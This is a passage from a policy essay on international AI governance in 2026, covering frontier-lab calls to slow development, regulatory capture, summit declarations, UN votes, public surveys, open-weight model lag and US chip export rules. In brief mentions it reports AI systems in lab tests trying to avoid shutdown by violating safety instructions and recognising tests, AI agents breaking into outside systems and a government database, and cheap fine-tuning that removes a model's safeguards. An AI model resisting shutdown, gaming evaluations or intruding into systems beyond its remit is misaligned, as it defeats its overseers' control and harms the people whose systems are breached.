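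The statement had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. Signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Many such people own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which is some evidence that the signers were sincere. But they asked only for the means to slow down if necessary. OpenAI endorsed the statement but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

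By September the companies were asking for more. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) wrote that OpenAI was "begging for someone to slow the AI race". Three days later, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within nine hours.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the campaign was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. The challenge was fair, because a company's willingness to accept losses for safety before any law requires it is better evidence of its sincerity than an essay is.

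The companies' first collective response was modest. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that on the same day *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

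Anthropic did more in November, when Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside companies, the waiting period, and measures to pace the frontier. The law would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, had begun working with embedded evaluators, and would try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

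Whether six weeks is a real sacrifice depends on the measure. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues meanwhile. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it, would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If every company waited 60 to 90 days, the delay would be about two months.

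All these estimates are very uncertain, but the difference between them makes sense. Anthropic may lose sales and some of its lead while the world gains very little time. One main purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, which a company would want to do anyway.

### How to tell regulatory capture from a sincere interest in safety

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a few companies in it, turns regulation to its own advantage. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a government can keep out competitors in ways that a company can't. A captured safety rule would do little to reduce the danger, and the largest companies could easily afford to comply with it while small ones could be driven out of business.

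Sacks argues that Amodei's plan would favor big labs. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge in its subtitle, that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that had over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). It would cover almost no start-ups and no businesses that adapt a small model for their own use.

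In October Sacks attacked a later draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, arguing that its training threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). An H100 chip working at 40% of its peak needs about 7 million hours to perform that many operations, which would cost some $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that amount. If the bill used the training threshold alone, much of his complaint would be justified, so the financial conditions matter a great deal.

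Exempting small companies best answers the charge of regulatory capture, but it leaves some of the danger outside the rules. Safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

In return for accepting rules, companies seeking regulatory capture would like a federal law that cancels stricter state laws and shields anyone who complies from lawsuits. Amodei asks for neither. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Anthropic's June framework would let Congress override state law only on specific matters, and only after passing rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

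OpenAI's record is less consistent. In March 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. That August its president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. Brockman and Altman now argue for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They may have changed their minds as their models grew more dangerous, but their political spending will be better evidence of that than their memos.

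Microsoft's part in the 2023 certification proposal deserves the same scrutiny. Two of the 12 authors, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked there. Trager and colleagues disclose this and note that the paper doesn't necessarily represent their employers' views. People who design rules for data centres need advice from people who run them, so their involvement alone proves nothing. Still, certifying states would benefit Microsoft by keeping most international inspectors out of its buildings, although its cloud business would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

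A company's motives can also be mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the bans removed their legal competition. Anthropic could have both kinds of motive when it argues that democracies must keep their lead in computing power over China. This policy follows from its stated fear of authoritarian AI and also handicaps its foreign competitors.

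Most of what the American companies asked for in 2026 was American law, which matters more for international rules than whether Amodei is sincere. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The companies' lobbying is likely to help an American licensing law far more than a treaty that offers China or poorer states something in return for joining.

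## Whether governments and publics want the same protections

Governments negotiating such a treaty would have to agree on which dangers it covers. "AI safety" can mean keeping a terrorist from designing a virus, or keeping a teenager from making fake nude pictures of a classmate. Few governments would object to either aim, but the two would require quite different rules, and different companies would have to follow them.

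### Different dangers under one name

In July 2026, a UN panel of 40 experts from 37 countries gave governments a common account of these dangers. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains no policy recommendations because the panel thought giving advice would politicise its science. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", according to a UN transcript of the launch.

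Catastrophic misuse is the danger that states most clearly share. The panel warns that advanced AI could let novices misuse biotechnology or attack computer systems, and both dangers cross borders. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. In laboratory tests, AI systems have tried to avoid being shut down by violating safety instructions. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. A government without frontier companies depends heavily on developers abroad to guard against both misuse and loss of control before release.

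Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and other dangers to children are already common. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. A national government can do more about this by itself, such as prosecuting the person who made the image and ordering local platforms to remove it, though it needs foreign help if the offender or the app is abroad.

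Bias and poor performance in local languages mostly harm the people developers considered least. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. A system that works well in English may give bad medical advice in Hausa.

Job loss worries people in many countries, but addressing it may not require a common rule. The panel cites American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes the difference as evidence that a country's institutions shape AI's effects. If so, taxes, training and labour law matter more for job loss than an international safety standard does.

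These dangers overlap more than they seem to. According to the United Nations panel, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. An attacker in London can use translation software to make a request in one of those languages, such as Hausa, so neglecting Hausa speakers also weakens protection for everyone else. Testing models in more languages would help both a Nigerian government that wants AI to work for its citizens and an American one that wants to keep it away from terrorists.

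### What governments signed at four summits

Each international AI summit produced a declaration, so we can compare what governments were willing to sign. The income groups below follow the World Bank's classification, which leaves out the Vatican.

| Summit | Signatories | High, middle and low income | United States and China | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18, 9 and 1 | Both signed | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control; also bias, privacy and disinformation |
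| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | 18, 8 and 1 | Only the United States signed | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 39, 17 and 1, plus the Vatican | Only China signed | Unequal access, jobs, energy use and false information |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | About 49, 37 and 4 | Both signed | Access, skills and growth; security in general terms |

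None of the four texts contains a binding duty. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing the danger, but a government could sign the declaration without changing anything at home.

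The ministers at the Seoul summit came closest to setting a rule. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) includes their plan to identify, with companies and others, the thresholds at which a model's risk becomes severe. They named two abilities that could take a model past such a threshold: giving terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

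The Paris statement has no thresholds. Its signatories (listed in Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning people's ability to find reliable information.

The New Delhi declaration dropped the word "safety" and used "voluntary" ten times (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It calls for "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and devotes most of its space to access, skills and economic growth. Fortune (2026) described the week in New Delhi as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

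The number of signatories more than tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while the safety content of the declarations shrank. The lists of signatories are weak evidence that poorer countries cared less about catastrophe and diluted the texts when they joined. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed all four declarations, including the Seoul passage about AI that copies itself, and more than half of the countries that signed in New Delhi were rich. The hosts also changed, and France and India were both more interested in using AI than Britain had been. The United States changed its government shortly before the Paris summit. Four summits are too few to separate these causes, but politics in Washington and the hosts' priorities explain the timing better than income does.

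The declarations are even weaker evidence about the poorest countries. Of the roughly 25 countries that the World Bank classifies as low-income, only Ethiopia, Gambia, Mozambique and Rwanda signed in New Delhi. According to a count cited by the United Nations panel, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

Refusing to sign a statement reveals more about a government's position than signing does, because refusal causes some small diplomatic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, as Business Standard (2025) reported, even though the list of countries later grew to 61 by Climate Action's count. The two appear together in every list of non-signatories, but their reasons were almost opposite. Britain wanted more protection, complaining that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national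 security. The United States feared too much regulation, as Vance's speech in Paris showed.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has usually adopted its resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. In 2024 it adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI and a Chinese-sponsored one on capacity building this way. It did the same in August 2025 with the resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

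Governments adopted the AI resolution by consensus but wanted different things from the new bodies. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for equitable access, capacity building and respect for sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence, human rights, and a role for people outside government. At the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it. It could have called for a vote on the AI resolution too, but let it pass without one.

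The United States did object six months later, when the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members. Its representative demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

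Support was nearly unanimous among the members that took part in the vote, but only 121 of 193 did. The other 72 may have had no delegate present or lost their vote over unpaid dues, so their absence shows neither support nor opposition. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, but said it supported the panel.

The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* points out that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China on the panel. Because UN votes often follow alliances and this one did not, it is better evidence of what governments want than most votes. But governments were approving a list of scientists who would write reports. A government could vote yes because it feared losing control of AI, because it hoped for computing power, or because it wanted its own expert on the panel.

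Which countries object also depends on the subject. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, on autonomous weapons, which lie outside civilian AI. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Neither vote divided rich countries from poor ones.

### What states asked for in Geneva and New York

The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first meeting of the Global Dialogue. Nearly 170 states took part. The speeches there are better evidence of governments' priorities than votes are, because each government chose what to talk about.

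In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars report that access to technology was the theme that recurred most. They think it is also the one on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. They found many calls for coordination or minimal governance but very little about where states would agree on rules to keep AI from endangering peace or security. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, had described the fear behind the demand for access in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), saying developing countries worry that AI is moving so fast that they "may not be able to recover and to catch up".

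The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on international human rights law, while the joint statement of the G77 and China didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Income doesn't explain this difference either. Japan, one of the richest countries present, also left human rights out, and Uruguay, which spoke for the G77 in the February debate, included them in its own statement. A bloc's statement contains what all its members can accept, so it leaves out whatever they disagree about.

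Protecting children was a common concern. Guterres told the meeting that any agreement must put safety first, "especially the safety of children", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, cited reports that 99% of deepfake content is sexually suggestive and that 96% of it targets women and girls.

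In September, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) attributes the count to the UN, which identified control, accountability and equitable access as the main issues. The count shows that AI now matters to most governments, but a leader who mentions AI may be calling for a treaty or trying to attract investors.

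On 23 September the Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, arguing that AI gives more people access to expertise they could misuse for cyberattacks or to make biological and chemical weapons. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Kratsios restated the American position that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position.

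Rich states raised the dangers of frontier AI more often, while poorer states put access to AI and capacity building first. China did the same in February, when it asked the scientific panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". This is a difference in priorities, which is easier to resolve than a conflict over aims.

Suppose a rich country values a rule on testing models for weapons risks at 8 and a rule against AI scams at 2, while a poorer country values the testing rule at 2 and the scam rule at 8. Each rule places a burden of 3 on each country. With the testing rule alone, the rich country gains 5 but the poorer one loses 1, so the poorer country refuses. The rich country refuses the scam rule alone for the same reason. If they adopt both rules, each country takes on a burden of 6 for something it values at 10, a net gain of 4.

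The short list of public-safety rules that Trager and colleagues proposed would exclude such trades. A longer list would give more governments a reason to sign but would take longer to negotiate. Governments might also fail to agree on definitions, because a rule against "false information" that protects voters in one country could help censors in another.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys can show whether the public shares these priorities. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, along with separate American samples. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally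 both.

A country's income is a poor guide to how worried its people are about AI. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, although Brazil is far poorer than the other four. In South Korea, which is about as rich as Italy, only 16% were.

Income is much more closely related to how much people have heard about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Low worry in a poor country may therefore mean that people have considered the dangers and accepted them, or that they have rarely thought about AI.

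People in poorer countries seem more hopeful about AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. In a 21-country survey used in the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, 70% of respondents in less developed countries expected AI to make them more productive. Across all 21 countries, half of respondents thought AI could automate their job, but six in ten expected it to create new opportunities.

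Region may matter as well as income. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. It asked them separately whether AI products and services made them nervous and whether they made them excited. About half agreed with each statement. People in English-speaking countries tended to be more nervous, while people in South-East Asia tended to be more excited, both in rich Singapore and in poorer Indonesia.

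Part of the enthusiasm in poorer countries may come from the sampling. Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that its samples in many developing countries are more urban, educated and well-off than the general population. The Melbourne study also used online panels. These surveys leave out people without internet access, such as unconnected farmers, who have less to gain from AI than people who use the internet daily.

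The surveys find broad support for AI rules. In the Melbourne study, 70% thought AI needed regulation and 76% wanted international laws. People disagree much more about who should make the rules. Pew found that in the median country 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. An Indian who is content with India's regulation may see little need for a foreign body to check it. A standards organisation led by the United States would start with the trust of about a third of people in a typical country.

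None of these questions required people to choose between dangers, so somebody who wants international laws on AI may be thinking of rogue superintelligence, fake videos or a lost job. The questions also didn't mention any drawbacks of international rules. Support might be very different if people were told that the rules would double the price of a popular chatbot or delay a new medical tool by a year.

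### Evidence that would settle the point

National laws are better evidence of what governments want than speeches, because governments must enforce them and companies must pay to comply. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. India adopted a similar rule in February 2026, and the EU's AI Act contains one too. Some very different governments have therefore already adopted rules on deepfakes. But binding safety duties for the most capable models exist mainly in richer places, such as the EU, South Korea, California and New York.

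This is some evidence against the view that states agree most about catastrophic risks. But a country with no frontier companies has no one at home to apply a frontier law to, so not having one doesn't prove that it is indifferent to those risks. It may be waiting for others to act.

An experiment could measure what people would give up for different protections. Researchers could show 1,500 people in each of 20 countries pairs of imaginary agreements and ask them to choose one from each pair. The agreements would differ at random in the danger they covered, their yearly cost to a household, who did the inspecting, and whether rival countries had joined. From enough of these choices, researchers could estimate how much more people would pay for protection against engineered viruses than against scams. They would need to set the costs as a share of local income, since $20 a year is a much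 bigger expense in Malawi than in Norway. They would also need to interview people in person where few have internet access.

Asking governments to accept a demanding duty would test whether they want the same protections. When the Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, states could start negotiating a single duty, such as reporting any serious AI incident to other affected countries within 72 hours. They could later record which states had ratified it and which had set up an office to do the reporting. If poorer states accepted the duty without asking for anything in return, the case for building on safety alone would look much stronger. If they accepted it only after someone offered to pay for the office, that would show that they want the protection but can't or won't fund it themselves.

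## Whether safety depends on states that build no frontier AI

How much a poor country's incident-reporting office helps other countries depends on the danger. It would help a little against online fraud and add almost nothing to research on why AI systems deceive people. But if somebody in that country were about to publish a dangerous model, the office could matter more than all its richer counterparts combined. Including other states in AI governance is mainly a question of fairness if a few states can make AI safe for everyone, but it is also a question of safety if one lax state can undo everyone else's work.

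### Three kinds of shared good

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) showed that public goods differ in how separate efforts combine. Suppose three countries work against an AI danger, and their efforts score 9, 8 and 1 out of 10.

| What protection depends on | Protection for everyone | AI example |
|---|---|---|
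| Total effort | 9 + 8 + 1 = 18 | Catching people who use AI for fraud |
| Best effort | 9 | Safety research |
| Weakest effort | 1 | Stopping a dangerous model from spreading |

Every fraudster the police catch means fewer scams, so a country that does little against fraud leaves a gap but does not cancel what the others do. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, it can publish the method for everyone. But if a single copy of a dangerous model is published, countries that kept their own copies secure are no longer protected by having done so.

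If the third country raised its effort from 1 to 4, protection against fraud would rise by a sixth, research would not improve, and protection against the model's spread would quadruple. The two stronger countries could not improve protection against spread by doing more at home, so they would have a selfish reason to pay for the third country's extra effort.

A new safety method protects people only if developers use it, and a country can leak a dangerous model only if somebody there has one. Preventing leaks therefore depends on the weakest effort among states where somebody could build, store or steal such a model. The disagreement is largely about how many such states there are.

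### Why a few states might be enough

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods covered by nuclear export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The United States and China also have more than four-fifths of the world's computing power, so a lax government elsewhere would struggle to host a secret attempt to build frontier AI.

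The size of future training runs strengthens this argument. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Such a run would be hard to hide because it would need tens of millions of H100 chips or their equivalent, and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

Belfield also named developments that would weaken the case, including better algorithms and ways to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have already improved a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.

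The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot's figure would leave out any work it saved by copying American models. Even so, the Kimi run would take about 4 million H100-hours at 40% of peak performance, which would cost about $8 million at $2 an hour. Staff, experiments and failed attempts would cost much more. Dozens of governments could afford the chips, though few could hire the people. The few states that can control who reaches the frontier first have much less control over who gets to the same point later.

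### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

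For governments, how far open-weight models lag the frontier in dangerous abilities matters more than their average lag. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 Anthropic model on narrow tasks, but only a November 2025 one on longer attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months in October.

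A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual lag held, open-weight models would match them between August and November. This estimate is rough because a sudden jump may take longer to copy than gradual progress.

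These figures don't show that stopping publication requires every state's help. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and American companies publish some too, so the two leading AI states could lengthen the lag considerably by themselves. Neither seems ready to do so. China promotes open-source AI abroad, and the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models have not so far covered open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

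Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. If Papadatos is right, free defensive tools will help least in the countries with the fewest people to install them.

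### What it costs to run or alter a model

Trager and colleagues expected actors in many states to gain dangerous abilities, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so a token takes about 64 billion operations. A billion tokens, enough text for several thousand books, would take 6.4 × 10^19 operations, or about 1/90,000 of the computation used to train the model.

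The hardware is affordable too. Kimi K2.5 is much smaller than Kimi K3 and would fit on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $770 a day to rent at $2 an hour each.

Altering a model can be cheaper still. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, gave one of Meta's open-weight models a little extra training to remove its safeguards, using a single chip and spending less than $200. The model then refused fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Newer models are larger and may resist this better, but The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI still found open models' safeguards easy to bypass, because nobody controls access to the models.

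A rule on large training runs can't prevent people from misusing models that are already public. A user's own government may be the only one able to stop the misuse, and it may have no specialist staff.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

States without frontier developers also play a part in AI safety when they host data centres, because a company can train a model in a country where it has no headquarters and few staff. Chinese developers have used data centres abroad to get round American chip controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

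Washington first tried to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. A January rule set a presumption that it would refuse such sales (Federal Register, 2026). In May, Quartz (2026) reported on whether companies had still obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through places like Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, told exporters in guidance that they needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company wherever it was.

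Renting chips from somebody else remained possible. The November 2026 rule addresses this in two ways:

- A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This applies anywhere in the world, including when a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.
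- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about seven months. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that are linked to work as one are counted together, so a developer can't avoid the limit by dividing a training run among several buildings. It might still use unconnected sites for separate experiments or for serving customers.

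Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

The host governments responded within days. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, told operators to comply with the US rules on AI chips (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Garekar warns that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

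The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the usual six months between Moonshot's major releases could become a year or more if it lost all foreign computing power. Z.ai's next flagship model was already late, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation, and the rule could delay it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes similarly bleak prospects for the industry.

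Slower releases would give defenders more time. Suppose a developer is four months behind the frontier at each release, and the frontier moves steadily. Its newest model is seven months behind on average if it releases one every six months, and ten months behind if it releases one every year.

But developers can adapt. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls.

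The rule supports both sides of the argument. The United States needed it because foreign data centres had weakened its earlier controls, so states without frontier developers clearly mattered. But because Malaysia's data centres depend on American chips, the United States got Malaysia to act without a treaty, a vote or a side payment. This shows that a leading AI state can sometimes compel the participation it needs.

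However, the rule's safety value is mostly incidental. BIS says the rule is meant to protect existing restrictions on sensitive American technology, and an American company can still train an untested model in Johor. The rule also formally removed an export control, which the government had never enforced, on the weights of some closed models. It is therefore much stricter about the chips used to train a model than about the model itself, which is far easier to move.

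### Whether AI companies move to places with weaker rules

The Malaysian data centres show that computing can move quickly when a government blocks it at home. They are weaker evidence that companies move abroad to avoid safety rules, because Chinese developers went there for chips they couldn't otherwise get.

Companies have so far been more likely to change or withhold a product than to move. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added age checks and privacy notices and restored the service within about a month. In 2024 Meta withheld a new set of models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, but kept its business there. California's frontier AI law has not caused large numbers of the companies it regulates to leave, though it requires little that they weren't already doing.

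A moderate safety rule probably costs too little for companies to move abroad to escape it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour in electricity prices is worth about $88 million a year, more than four times a $20 million bill for testing and paperwork. Staff, investors and customers also keep companies where they are.

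A strict rule could change this. If a licence delayed a product worth $500 million a month by half a year, avoiding the delay would be worth $3 billion, enough to cover large relocation costs. Lax jurisdictions may therefore matter little while rules require only tests and reports, but much more if the leading states ever agree to a pause. The companies most likely to use lax jurisdictions may be new ones, which have no existing offices or staff to relocate.

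A government can reduce developers' incentive to move by basing its rules on where a model is sold instead of where it is developed. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. But this approach doesn't restrain a developer that publishes its weights anonymously or doesn't want European customers.

### What states in the middle can bargain with

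Countries that supply chip-making equipment can stop others from building up computing power. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and Japan and Germany supply other parts that are hard to replace. Such restrictions work slowly because they don't affect chips a country already has, and they encourage that country to develop substitutes. The Dutch government acted under American pressure, so its control of a vital machine has not given it much freedom to set its own terms.

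Large consumer markets can influence how companies build their models. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $900 million for a company that earns $30 billion. The effect outside Europe depends on whether a company can make a separate European version. A company can easily hide a feature from European users, but if it has to test whether the underlying model can help someone make biological weapons, everyone benefits from the test. India has far more people than the EU, but companies earn much less from each of them, so a threat to close the Indian market may influence companies less than India's population suggests.

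Countries that host data centres have legal authority over the buildings, which Washington lacks. They can inspect the sites, see electricity records, question the owners and find out who rents the chips. A safety agreement would need this kind of information. If Malaysia offered it in return for reliable chip supplies and a say in the testing rules, both sides could gain.

Malaysia would have a weak bargaining position alone, because a developer could rent chips in Thailand instead. The Business Times also reports that some Asian data centres are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, a switch that would increase their dependence on the United States. Hosts would do better to agree on common conditions, perhaps through ASEAN, which includes four of the five countries the rule names. Belfield, like Trager and colleagues, proposes selling advanced chips only to certified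 states. That would make the hosts' chip supply more predictable, provided Washington honoured the certificates.

### Whose participation each risk requires

The main risks differ in how many states have to act, and a single list of required signatories would not fit them all.

| Risk | Which effort matters | States that have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a new frontier model | Weakest among frontier builders | The United States and China, and hosts of their largest data centres |
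| Publication of a dangerous model | Weakest among states with capable developers | Mainly the United States and China now; more as training gets cheaper |
| Theft of a model's weights | Weakest among states where companies store copies | The leading AI states and every host of a frontier model |
| Biological attack planned with a public model | Weakest among suppliers of dangerous materials | Every state whose companies make DNA to order |
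| Cyberattacks with a public model | Total effort, and the weakest where a state shelters attackers | Nearly all states |
| Fraud and sexual deepfakes | Total effort | Nearly all states, especially those with many offenders |
| Poor methods for testing models | Best effort | One capable state that shares its results |

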